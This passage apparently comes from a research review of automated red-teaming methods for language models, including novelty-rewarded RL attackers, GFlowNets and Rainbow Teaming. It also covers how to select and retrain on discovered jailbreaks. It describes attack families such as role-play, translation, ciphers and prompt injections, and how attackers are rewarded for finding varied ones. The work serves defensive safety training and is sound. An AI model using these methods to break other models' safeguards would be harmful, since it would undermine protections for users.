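Lee and colleagues found no working prompts with this method against Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat, although Hong and colleagues had reported toxic responses from a Llama 2 model. The disagreement may be due to the hate-speech classifier that Hong and colleagues used as a judge. When Lee and colleagues tried the same classifier on Llama 2, it gave a score of 0.96 to a polite refusal to help poison an invented group of people, while Llama Guard gave that response 0.02. An attacker rewarded by such a judge can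 learn to produce a wide variety of prompts that the model refuses.

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify a flaw in the novelty reward. The reward depends on a prompt's average similarity to the whole history, which hardly changes as new prompts are added. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and finds an unusual one, with an average similarity of 0.10 to the rest. After it repeats that prompt 100 times, the average is only about 0.11, so the copies keep earning nearly the full reward. DiveR-CT compares each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. After 16 copies, the average similarity to those neighbours reaches 1, and further copies earn no novelty reward.

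DiveR-CT also requires the attacker only to keep the judge's average score above a threshold, such as 0.7, rather than maximise it. The weight on the score rises when the average is below the threshold and falls when it is above, so the attacker can then focus on variety. Zhao and colleagues argue that a prompt scoring 0.96 is hardly more useful than one scoring 0.83, particularly since the judge is imperfect.

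To compare the methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the curiosity-driven attacker until it and DiveR-CT both succeeded on about 69% of attempts. DiveR-CT's average embedding distance was then only slightly higher, at 0.39 against 0.36, but its Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains, was nearly 50% higher.

They then tested the attacks as training data. They kept the prompts from each attacker that the judge scored above 0.5, paired them with refusals drawn from a list of 50, and added two ordinary instructions for every refusal. They fine-tuned an instruction-following GPT-2 model on each set, with three runs per attacker, and tested the results on three outside collections of harmful prompts: AART, SAP and AdvBench. The models trained on DiveR-CT's attacks resisted best, followed by those trained on curiosity-driven attacks. The models trained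 on attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning came last, although that attacker had the highest success rate, at 88.5%.

This is good evidence that variety itself helps, because the two best attackers had matching success rates, every training prompt had passed the judge, and the test prompts came from neither attacker. But GPT-2 is tiny and had little safety training, so the results may reflect the model learning to refuse at all. Zhao and colleagues checked general ability on standard benchmarks, which wouldn't measure whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

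### Rewards for differing from one's own earlier attempts

An attacker can produce novel attacks across a whole training run and still repeat itself on a goal it has just achieved. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trains the attacker to vary its attacks on the same goal. After each attempt, the attacker learns whether it succeeded and, either way, has to write a different prompt for that goal. It makes five attempts per goal in training and ten in testing.

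Its reward is a product of four parts: the success of the attack, its similarity to an example prompt for the goal, its difference from earlier attempts, and a penalty for length. Multiplying them means that the attacker can't make up for a very low score on one by doing well on the others. The similarity part applies only to the first attempt, and the difference part only to later ones. For attempt T, the difference is

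$$1-\max_{t<T}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the prompt from attempt t. Taking the maximum compares the new prompt with the most similar earlier one, so a copy gets no reward, however different the other attempts were. Beutel and colleagues compute $\phi_{\text{style}}$ by taking the prompt's embedding and subtracting the part that the goals' embeddings can account for. What remains should mostly describe how the prompt makes its request. They introduced this style measure after noticing that attacks on different goals often followed the same pattern, such as a request for a satirical op-ed.

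The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The first two columns give average embedding distances, and the last shows how often the response met the specific goal the attacker was given.

| Attacker | Variety | Variety of style | Success | Met the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
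| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Goal-specific rewards | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Also rewarded for differing | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Also rewarded for differing in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The reward for differing in style made the attacks far more varied than ordinary reinforcement learning did, though they succeeded somewhat less often. Only the attackers trained with a reward for differing produced more varied prompts as the sequence went on, even though the others were also told to try something different each time. Letting an ordinary attacker continue after a success is therefore unlikely to add much variety.

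The usual attack success rate would not show any of this. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best of the ten attempts in each sequence, both the ordinary attacker and the ones rewarded for varying their attacks reached 100%.

The results in the last column are less encouraging, because most of the successful attacks drew out something harmful other than what the goal specified. The success reward averaged a general harm score and a goal-specific one, so an attacker could get half of it while ignoring the goal. A developer who counted these attacks as coverage of the assigned goals would be badly mistaken. Beutel and colleagues also warn against relying on embedding distance, because the curiosity-driven attacks scored higher on it but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

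In a second task, the attacker wrote prompt injections for web pages and tool outputs. The only reward for success came from the goal-specific judge, so the attacker couldn't ignore the goal. The attackers rewarded for variety succeeded 35% to 42% of the time, and their attacks were nearly as varied as the untrained attacker's. These experiments measured the attacks and didn't include training a model to resist them.

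*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, April 2026) varied the attacker's instructions instead. For each goal, a language model wrote up to 100 specific examples and 20 disguises, and each instruction paired one example with one disguise. Training the open model Qwen3-8B on these instructions raised its success rate on the training goals from 34% to 85%. But its successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model, and the paper concludes that reinforcement learning "does not automatically improve diversity". Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied.

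Adding a reward for variety had mixed results. In one setup, it made the attacks more varied than the untrained model's and more successful on new goals. In another, which had worked best without the reward, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless. Padmakumar and colleagues ran each setup only once and couldn't explain the failure. Their reward measured how much each prompt differed from a fixed set of attacks by the untrained model, not from the attacker's other prompts, so an attacker could earn a high reward by repeating one unusual prompt. The researchers left training a defender on the attacks to future work.

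### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, changes the aim of training. The attacker learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt that is nearly as good as the best one appears nearly as often. Lee and colleagues train theirs by minimising

$$\big(\log Z+\log \pi(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2$$

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the intended proportion. In their version, R(x) is the harm score raised to a power, multiplied by a measure of how natural the prompt sounds.

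The power controls the trade-off between success and variety. Lee and colleagues set it to 10. Two equally natural prompts with harm scores of 0.95 and 0.90 would then appear in a ratio of about 63 to 37, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would keep only the first. An equally natural prompt with a score of 0.5 would appear about 600 times less often than the one with 0.95.

Proportional sampling prevents one prompt from crowding out the others, but an attack family with many working prompts can still crowd out a family with few. If 1,000 role-plays and 10 ciphers all earn the same reward, 99% of the samples will be role-plays.

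By itself, the GFlowNet found working attacks against Gemma-2b-it only 12% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they collected every first-stage prompt that passed thresholds for harm and naturalness and trained a new attacker to imitate them, giving each prompt equal weight. This raised success to 85%, and it worked because they had kept all the successes from the first stage. In their Llama 2 experiment, the second stage took about two hours, compared with 42 for the first.

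Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers and had Gemma-2b-it write a refusal to each prompt. They then safety-tuned a separate copy of the model on each attacker's set and tested every copy against all the attackers. The copy trained on the two-stage attacker's prompts was the most robust to prompts from the other reinforcement learning attackers. None of the other copies could resist the two-stage attacker.

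The comparison is limited evidence that varied attacks make better training data, because the two-stage set also had more distinct successful attacks than the other two. The REINFORCE set was essentially one prompt repeated, and none of the curiosity-driven prompts had worked on Gemma in the first place. For the same reasons, those two attackers were easy to resist.

Kwon and colleagues' Stable-GFlowNet makes a closer comparison possible. They argue that GFlowNets can still collapse because training has to estimate Z, and a bad estimate pushes the attacker towards a narrow set of prompts. Their loss compares two prompts at a time:

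$$\Big[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big]^2$$

Z would appear in both probabilities, so it cancels. Two further changes deal with errors by the judge. Training skips pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to a prompt whose least likely words look like gibberish. Without a constraint on gibberish, neither version of the GFlowNet found a working attack, because the judge gave meaningless text a modest harm score and the attackers learned to produce it.

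Removing Z seems to matter more than comparing pairs. Replacing Z with a simple average over each batch of prompts raised the number of clusters from 67 to 106, about the same as the 108 from comparing pairs. Skipping the noisy pairs, which only the pairwise version allows, raised the number to 121.

Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to refuse the attacks found by each method. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded against each copy.

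| Attacker | No safety tuning | Tuned on GFlowNet | Tuned on Jailbreak-R1 | Tuned on Rainbow Teaming | Tuned on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

In one run, the older GFlowNet method produced 962 successful attacks in 15 clusters, and the newer one produced 976 in 107 clusters. Because the two sets are almost the same size, the difference in robustness between the copies tuned on them should come mostly from variety. The copy tuned on the newer method's attacks blocked nearly all of the older method's prompts, while the copy tuned on the older method's attacks let through 22.5% of the newer method's. Jailbreak-R1 is a better test of whether robustness generalises,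 because it is unrelated to both methods. It succeeded 3.0% of the time against the copy tuned on the older method's attacks and 0.6% against the other, although it succeeded only 7.4% of the time before tuning.

Resemblance to the test attacks may have mattered more than variety. Jailbreak-R1's 79 successful attacks were almost all different, and Kwon and colleagues repeated them to make a training set of about 900. The copy trained on that set was still much weaker against Stable-GFlowNet than the copy trained on the older GFlowNet's attacks, which fell into 15 clusters. The two GFlowNets share a starting model and a method, so their attacks probably resemble each other.

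Both groups' attackers choose what to request as well as how to request it. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is the plain request "Develop a plan for disrupting the work of a pharmacy." Much of the variety may therefore be in what the attackers request. These experiments suggest that covering more harmful requests makes a model more robust, but they provide little evidence on whether a second attack family helps for a goal that the red-teamer has already achieved with another.

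### A grid with one attack in each cell

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds categories of attack into the search by storing prompts in an archive. The archive is a grid with ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role-play and misspellings, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random, along with a different cell to fill. It favours cells whose current prompts score poorly.
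2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it.
3. The target responds to the new prompt.
4. A judge compares this response with the one drawn by the cell's current prompt, and the cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the method on JailbreakBench's 100 goals, with ten styles for each goal. The resulting 1,000 prompts achieved more of the goals than 2,000 prompts from PAIR, and they were much more varied.

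The grid ensures that every combination gets a prompt, but the prompt may not fit its combination, because the program files each prompt under the style it requested without checking the style of the result. New prompts are rewrites of old ones, so a trick that works in one cell can also spread to many others. Kwon and colleagues observed this spread and think it makes Rainbow Teaming's attacks easy to block once a model has learned the pattern.

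Samvelyan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the archive's prompts made models more resistant to unseen attacks and to further rounds of Rainbow Teaming, without making them less helpful. Kwon and colleagues got much less favourable results. After they trained a model on Rainbow Teaming's attacks, 83.2% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded against it. But they seem to have had very few attacks to train on. By one of their counts, 38 of Rainbow Teaming's 1,024 prompts succeeded (3.7%), while another puts its success rate at 66%. If the lower figure is right, the training set consisted of 38 prompts repeated many times, so the experiment was a poor test of training on a full archive.

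Rainbow Teaming keeps searching after the first success, since a better prompt can always replace the one in a cell. This depends on the judge comparing responses in pairs. If it scored each response out of ten instead, the first prompt to score ten would in effect end the search in that cell, because no later prompt could score higher. Samvelyan and colleagues chose pairwise comparison partly for this reason.

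A red-teamer could also stop at the first success in each cell (each combination of goal and attack family) instead of at the first success for each goal. In the earlier example of 100 goals, the success rates were 20% for role-play, 4% for translation and 1% for ciphers. Stopping once per goal again yields 80 role-plays, 16 translations and 4 ciphers, and takes about 1,200 queries if each attempt uses one method chosen at random. Stopping once per cell, with up to 40 attempts in each, yields 100 role-plays, 80 translations and 33 ciphers, and takes about 5,800 queries.

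Extra queries explain only part of the improvement. If the first red-teamer spent 5,800 queries on additional goals, it would find about 387 role-plays, 77 translations and 19 ciphers. The second red-teamer finds more ciphers with the same number of queries because closing the easy cells early moves queries to the hard ones.

Stopping per cell still has drawbacks. The grid doesn't cover attack families that nobody thought to include, and each cell supplies only one example of its family. False positives are most common in hard cells, as they were for hard goals. With the earlier judge, which wrongly accepts 1% of failures, about half of the accepted ciphers in this example would be failures, and each would end the search in its cell. Under Rainbow Teaming's rule, a later, more harmful response can replace such a mistake.

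*RainbowPlus* (2025) removes the limit of one prompt per cell. It stores every prompt that scores at least 0.6 and isn't too similar to others, and it tries 20 rewrites in each round instead of one. Easy cells can then fill up with many more attacks than hard ones, so a developer who wants balanced training data would still have to limit how many come from each cell.

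## Choosing a subset that covers the attacks found

A developer who keeps every successful attack may end up with more than people can check or than are worth training on. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 2,400 examples in about one GPU-hour, and they estimate that WildJailbreak's 262,000 examples would take 289 GPU-hours. They also cite earlier evidence that over-refusal increases once a training set contains more than about 2,000 safety examples.

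Choosing the subset at random keeps the imbalance of the original set. Ten attacks drawn from 80 role-plays, 16 translations and 4 ciphers would include no cipher 65% of the time. If the developer knows each attack's goal or family, the simplest remedy is to pick from each goal or family in turn. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), a method for building safety benchmarks, cycles through the goals and picks the unused prompt that broke the most models for each one.

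Without such labels, the developer needs a rule that works from the attacks themselves. A similar problem arises in active learning, which usually starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, such as photographs, and enough money to label only some of them. An algorithm picks a batch, people label it, and the developer trains a model on the labelled examples before the algorithm picks the next batch. Some algorithms choose by uncertainty, picking the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain, while others choose by coverage, picking examples that together represent the whole pool.

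### Why the most uncertain examples resemble each other

Retraining a large network after every label would take too long, so the algorithm has to use the same model's scores to choose hundreds or thousands of examples at once. If one blurry photograph of a deer confuses that model, fifty similar ones will too, and all fifty may enter the batch. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, point out that labelling one of them might have resolved the model's uncertainty about the rest.

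Better estimates of uncertainty don't solve this. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) gave one algorithm the true labels so that it could favour the images with the highest actual loss, but choosing images at random still worked better. When they plotted 1,000 images chosen by the algorithm, large parts of the pool contained none of them.

Selecting jailbreaks by success has the same flaw. The judge scores every attack against the model as it was before training, so the hundredth version of a role-play can score as high as the first, even if training on the first few would have stopped it.

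### The core-set method

Sener and Savarese ignore uncertainty and choose examples only by their distance from each other, measured between the network's internal representations. For any chosen set S, each point in the pool has a distance to its nearest chosen point. The largest of these distances is the covering radius. The core-set method looks for the k points that make it as small as possible:

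$$\min_{|S|=k}\;\max_{i}\;\min_{j\in S} d(x_i,x_j)$$

Finding the best set is impractical for a large pool, but a simple procedure comes close.

1. Start with one point, or with the points that already have labels.
2. For every other point, find the distance to the nearest chosen point.
3. Add the point for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k points.

The resulting radius is never more than twice the smallest possible one.

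Suppose six successful attacks lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5 and 9. The first four could be versions of one role-play, the fifth a translation and the last a cipher. If a developer keeps the first three found, at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the cipher is 8.8 away from the nearest attack in the training data. Farthest-point selection starting from 0 picks 9 next, then 5, which is 4 away from its nearest chosen point and farther than any other remaining attack. Every attack is then within 0.3 of a chosen one. The smallest possible radius is 0.2, which the developer would get by replacing 0 with 0.1 or 0.2.

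Sener and Savarese also proved a bound that explains why the radius matters. If the model fits the chosen examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$\text{average loss over the pool}\;\le\; c\,\delta+\sqrt{\frac{L^2\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

Here δ is the covering radius, n is the size of the pool, L is the highest possible loss, and c is larger when the loss or the correct label can change abruptly between neighbouring examples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of chosen examples, so adding another improves it only if that reduces the radius. Adding the role-play at 0.3 to the first three would reduce the radius only from 8.8 to 8.7.

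The method beat random choice and all the uncertainty-based methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (images of house numbers). Its advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, which fits the theory, because c grows with the number of classes.

### Combining uncertainty with coverage

Ash and colleagues' method, Batch Active learning by Diverse Gradient Embeddings (BADGE), measures distance by how each example would change the model. The true label is unknown, so BADGE treats the model's most likely answer as correct and computes the gradient of the loss for the network's last layer. If the model gives the classes probabilities $p_1$ to $p_C$, its most likely answer is ŷ, and z is its internal representation of the example, then the gradient's squared length is

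$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{C}p_i^2+1-2p_{\hat y}\Big)\,\|z\|^2$$

The gradient's length reflects the model's uncertainty. With two classes and equal z, a 50% prediction gives a gradient 50 times as long as a 99% prediction. Its direction shows which weights the example would change, and in which way.

BADGE picks its first example at random. It then picks each further example with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient of an example already chosen. Examples the model predicts with high confidence all have short gradients, which lie close together, so BADGE rarely picks many of them. An exact copy of a chosen example has zero probability of being picked. On the line above, the same rule starting from 0 would pick the cipher next with probability 76%, the translation with 24%, and another role-play with 0.1%.

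Ash and colleagues compared seven algorithms on seven datasets with three kinds of network, in batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. BADGE generally matched or beat the best alternative. Choosing the examples with the smallest gap between the model's top two answers worked equally well in batches of 100 and 1,000 but fell behind in batches of 10,000, as we'd expect if near-duplicates were the problem. The core-set method often did worse than random choice on complex images when the network wasn't convolutional, because such networks learned poor representations and the distances between examples were not very informative.

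A developer doing refusal training wouldn't need to guess the label, because the right response to every real attack is a refusal. Comparing the gradients of the refusal loss would then show directly whether training on two attacks changes the model in the same way, however different their wording.

### Small budgets and large ones

Rare examples aren't always the most useful ones. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that typical examples help most when the budget is small, and uncertain or unusual ones when it is large. In their simplest model, 80% of the data is easy to learn and 20% is hard, and each hard example teaches a tenth as much as an easy one. With m₁ easy and m₂ hard examples, the error is

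$$0.8\,e^{-m_1}+0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}$$

At first, adding easy examples reduces the error 40 times as fast as adding hard ones. That advantage shrinks as the model masters the easy region. If the developer has been sampling at random, hard examples become the better choice once m₁ + m₂ passes about 4.7. (These are units of the formula, not counts of real images.)

TypiClust divides the pool into as many clusters as there are examples to label, then picks the example in each cluster that lies closest to its neighbours. It was tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and several versions of ImageNet, mostly with one to ten labels per class in each round. With ten labels chosen this way, a network that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 39.4 points more than when the ten images to label were chosen at random. Both steps of the method mattered. Without clustering, the most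 typical images were nearly identical, and picking a random image from each cluster worked less well. With so few labels, choosing the examples a network was least certain about worked badly, even when that network had been trained on the whole labelled dataset.

*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) explains why the core-set method also performs poorly with few labels. It has to cover every point, so when it can pick only a handful of examples, they come from the edges of the pool. The paper's alternative, ProbCover, fixes a radius δ and covers as many points as it can. At each step it picks the example with the most uncovered neighbours within δ, then marks those neighbours as covered. This method is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many points as the best possible selection.

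The theory behind ProbCover concerns a classifier that gives each new example the label of the nearest chosen one. Its error is at most

$$(1-\text{coverage})+(1-\text{purity})$$

Coverage here is the share of the data within δ of a chosen example, and purity is the share of examples whose neighbours within δ all have the same label. A larger δ raises coverage but lowers purity.

With a budget of one and δ set to 0.3, ProbCover would pick a role-play from the line, which covers four of the six attacks. The best core-set of size one is the translation at 5, which is nearest to the middle but resembles none of the other attacks. With a budget of three, both methods cover all six. Yehuda and colleagues also saw ProbCover's advantage disappear at larger budgets on CIFAR-10. With 100 labels, ProbCover beat the core-set method. When they started from 1,000 labels and added 1,000, only ProbCover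 clearly improved on random choice. When they started from 5,000 and added 5,000, the core-set method clearly improved on random choice and ProbCover came last.

A developer choosing a few dozen jailbreaks should therefore probably start with a typical example from each large group and add unusual ones later. But nobody knows at what size a budget stops being small for refusal training, and Hacohen and colleagues stress that this depends on the task. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) gives a procedure for testing whether a budget is small or large before choosing a method.

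### What happens with safety data

Li and colleagues tested coverage on harmful requests. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject such as fraud or biological weapons. They kept the features that responded more often to safety data than to ordinary instructions. Their algorithm then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new features per word.

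They trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on each selection of 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core, one of the datasets Wu and colleagues built to vary in more than vocabulary. The table shows how often these models gave unsafe responses.

| How the prompts were chosen | S-Eval jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | S-Eval direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.3% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Clusters of general embeddings | 24.4% | 17.8% | 7.5% |
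| Most new safety features | 16.9% | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| Most new safety features per word | 17.3% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Fewest safety features | 26.4% | 21.8% | 6.8% |

Choosing prompts by clustering general embeddings was barely better than choosing at random, while choosing them to cover safety features reduced unsafe responses to jailbreaks by seven to ten percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that topic and vocabulary influence general embeddings too much. Without the adjustment for length, the algorithm favoured long prompts, which helped against jailbreaks but made the model worse at refusing direct requests.

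The last row weakens the case for coverage, although Li and colleagues read it as support. Deliberately covering as few features as possible raised unsafe responses to jailbreaks by only two points and did better than random choice on direct requests. If coverage alone explained the gains, avoiding it should have made the results worse than this. The comparison also includes only harmful requests, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

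Doubling the amount of data may matter more than choosing it well. In another of their tests, training on 2,400 random prompts from TRIDENT-Core reduced unsafe responses to the S-Eval jailbreaks to 10.0%, compared with 17.3% for 1,200 chosen prompts. The gap is so large that the training settings may also have differed. The model trained on the larger random set refused 48% of harmless requests on average. Li and colleagues' finished dataset, half of which is harmless requests that look harmful, reduced this to 28%.

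The other main test, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, used preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They represented a pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, as a cheap stand-in for the direction in which training would push the model. Their algorithm rewards strong signals that point in different directions. For two pairs of strengths $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity K, its measure of joint value is essentially the logarithm of

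$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-K^2)$$

Two identical pairs have a K of 1, so the product is zero however strong they are.

They selected 10,000 or 30,000 pairs from a pool of 259,000. Robustness here means 100% minus the average attack success rate on four jailbreak benchmarks.

| Training data for Llama 3.2 3B | 10,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| Clusters | 90.7% | 89.8% |
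| Signal strength only | 90.8% | 96.1% |
| Strength and variety | 95.6% | 96.6% |

The untrained model scored 74.6%, and training on the whole pool raised that to 97.7%. Tripling the amount of randomly chosen data barely changed the score here, unlike in Li and colleagues' tests, while better selection closed most of the gap. Rewarding variety added nearly five points with 10,000 pairs but only half a point with 30,000, perhaps because a large enough selection includes most kinds of pair anyway.

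That half-point may understate the danger of ranking by strength, because the version in the table ranked pairs within each source dataset, which already spreads the choices across datasets. When Zhang, Nian and colleagues instead took the strongest pairs overall, the attack success rate rose from 10.5% to 25.5% on WildJailbreak and from 2.9% to 21.4% for AutoDAN. They found that this rule picked pairs that were easy in the same way.

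*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that the amount of training data affected attack success more than its variety did. It trained models on controlled selections of topics and jailbreak styles, and more variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) selected examples without measuring coverage. It scored each one by how sharply a reasoning model's inclination to refuse drops just before it answers. Training on 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples chosen this way made the model about as safe as training on all of them. Using Llama Guard to pick out the unsafe cases took 5,616 examples for a similar result.

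The most likely explanation is that WildJailbreak mixes thousands of tactics at random, so even its 700 highest-scoring examples are probably varied. If an attacker finds one trick and repeats it, its successful attacks will be much less varied, and whether we select for strength or coverage should matter more. This is a guess, because none of these experiments selected from the successes of a single search.

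### When attackers look for the gaps

Active learning usually assumes that future examples will come from the same distribution as the pool. That is reasonable for photographs, but attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. If training covers 95% of the known attacks and blocks all of those, an ordinary user who happens on a known attack at random will succeed 5% of the time, but an attacker who tries 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works, and can reuse it.

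This favours the core-set method, which reduces the largest gap, over ProbCover, which reduces the number of attacks left uncovered. In the line example, a single role-play covers two thirds of the successes, but training on it is of little use against someone who knows a cipher.

But the core-set method is also more sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If the judge had wrongly accepted a garbled prompt at 20, farthest-point selection from 0 would pick that prompt first and the cipher at 9 second. In a subset of three, that would leave no room for the translation. Sener and Savarese let a more elaborate version of their algorithm ignore outliers, but only one point in 10,000, which is far below the error rate in a typical set of judged jailbreaks. Zhang, Nian and colleagues give less weight to pairs that are unusual for their source, but this would also make a real attack from a rare family less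 likely to be selected.

Having people read the selected attacks is a better safeguard. They can read a few hundred even when the full set is too large to review. The developer can then remove the mistakes, along with any attacks that a model can't learn to refuse, and run the selection again.

Choosing a subset this way depends on measuring distance so that it reflects the weakness each attack exploits. ProbCover lost much of its advantage when Yehuda and colleagues measured distance between raw pixels instead of learned representations. General text embeddings may also work poorly for jailbreaks, because they partly reflect the subject of the request. A developer can check this quickly by labelling a hundred attacks by family and seeing whether each attack's nearest neighbours belong to the same family.

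Even a perfect distance measure can't select attacks that the search never found. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains monitors for AI agents, needed new red-teaming to fill such gaps because recordings of agents at work contained few examples of some kinds of failure and none of others. Adding 512 red-teamed examples increased the share of reporting faults nearly eightfold and the share of incident-response failures more than threefold.

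## Retraining the model between searches

A developer can also look for gaps in the training data by training the model on the attacks found so far and then attacking it again. This is the best argument for stopping at the first success, because if training has fixed the weakness behind that success, the next search can only succeed by exploiting a different one. Several short searches with retraining in between might therefore cover as much as one long search.

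### What happens when training closes a family

The attacker in the earlier example succeeds through role-play on 20% of attempts, through translation on 4% and through a cipher on 1%. If training on the first successes stops every role-play attack and leaves the other chances unchanged, each attempt then succeeds 5% of the time. In the next search, the first success is a translation with probability 0.04/0.05 = 80% and a cipher with probability 20%, and finding it takes 20 attempts on average instead of 4. If another round of training stops translations too, only ciphers remain, and the average search takes 100 attempts.

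The table shows what a red-teamer with 100 goals can expect, with no limit on the length of a search.

| | Queries | Role-plays | Translations | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 400 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| After closing role-play | 2,000 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| After closing translation too | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All three searches | 12,400 | 80 | 96 | 124 |
| One long search of the original model | 12,400 | 2,480 | 496 | 124 |

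The three searches produce much better balanced data than the first search alone, but the long search of the original model finds just as many ciphers with the same number of queries. When every attempt has fixed chances, retraining doesn't make rare attacks easier to find. It makes the searches longer, which undoes the effect of stopping early, and it spares the developer 2,400 surplus role-plays. A red-teamer who kept attacking the original model and ignored further role-plays would do equally well.

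Retraining helps when the attacker favours whatever works best. In the earlier example, an attacker that always tries role-play before translation found 0.012 translations per query when it stopped at the first success and 0.020 when it made every attempt. Once retraining makes the model refuse all role-plays, the attacker that stops early finds 0.019, because role-play no longer ends any of its searches.

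The advantage is even larger for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which may have stopped using translation because role-play worked slightly better. A longer search won't bring translation back. But once the model learns to refuse role-plays, translation earns the highest reward, so the attacker's training favors it.

Retraining also removes the need to define in advance what counts as a new kind of attack, whereas novelty rewards require a measure of similarity and grids require a list of categories. If an attack still works after retraining, the earlier data didn't teach the model to refuse it, even when its wording resembles earlier attacks.

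This assumes that training stops every attack in a family, which it may not. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 12% of past-tense attacks still succeeded against a model trained only on past-tense attacks. If training reduces role-play's chance of success from 20% to 5% instead of to zero, role-play will still account for half of the first successes in the next round of searches.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) observed the kind of shift that the example predicts in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. Their attacker, a reasoning model, started from strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten papers on jailbreaks. It attacked RR, an open model with extra training against jailbreaks, on 4,000 goals. Fiction and role-play made up about 25% of its successes, more than any other kind. After one round of retraining they made up less than 5%, and the most common kinds were technical abstraction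 (24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (22%).

These weren't entirely new, since technical framing and indirect language had ranked second and third in the first round and mostly just moved up a place. There were also far fewer successful attacks to classify. With eight attempts at each of 100 new goals, the attacker succeeded on 73% of the goals before the retraining, 4% afterwards, and 9% once it had trained further against the new model.

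The same experiment tested a retention rule, but for training the attacker rather than the model it attacked. Wang and colleagues trained attackers of three sizes on either every successful attack for each goal or just one, then tested them on RR and another hardened model. Keeping every success gave a higher attack success rate in five of the six comparisons. The largest gap was 78% against 66%, but most gaps were small for a test with 100 goals.

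### An attacker that starts again after each round

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) makes retraining the model part of training the attacker, which is a GFlowNet.

1. The attacker trains against the target model for 1,000 steps. The program stores every prompt whose response a classifier scores as harmful.
2. The target writes a refusal to each stored prompt, under instructions to refuse, and trains on these refusals.
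3. The program returns the attacker to its starting weights and clears its record of recent prompts.
4. The cycle repeats until the attacker has trained for 5,000 steps in total. A final attacker then learns to imitate the prompts stored in all the rounds.

The attacker is reset because one that has specialised in a single kind of prompt tends to keep producing such prompts after they stop working.

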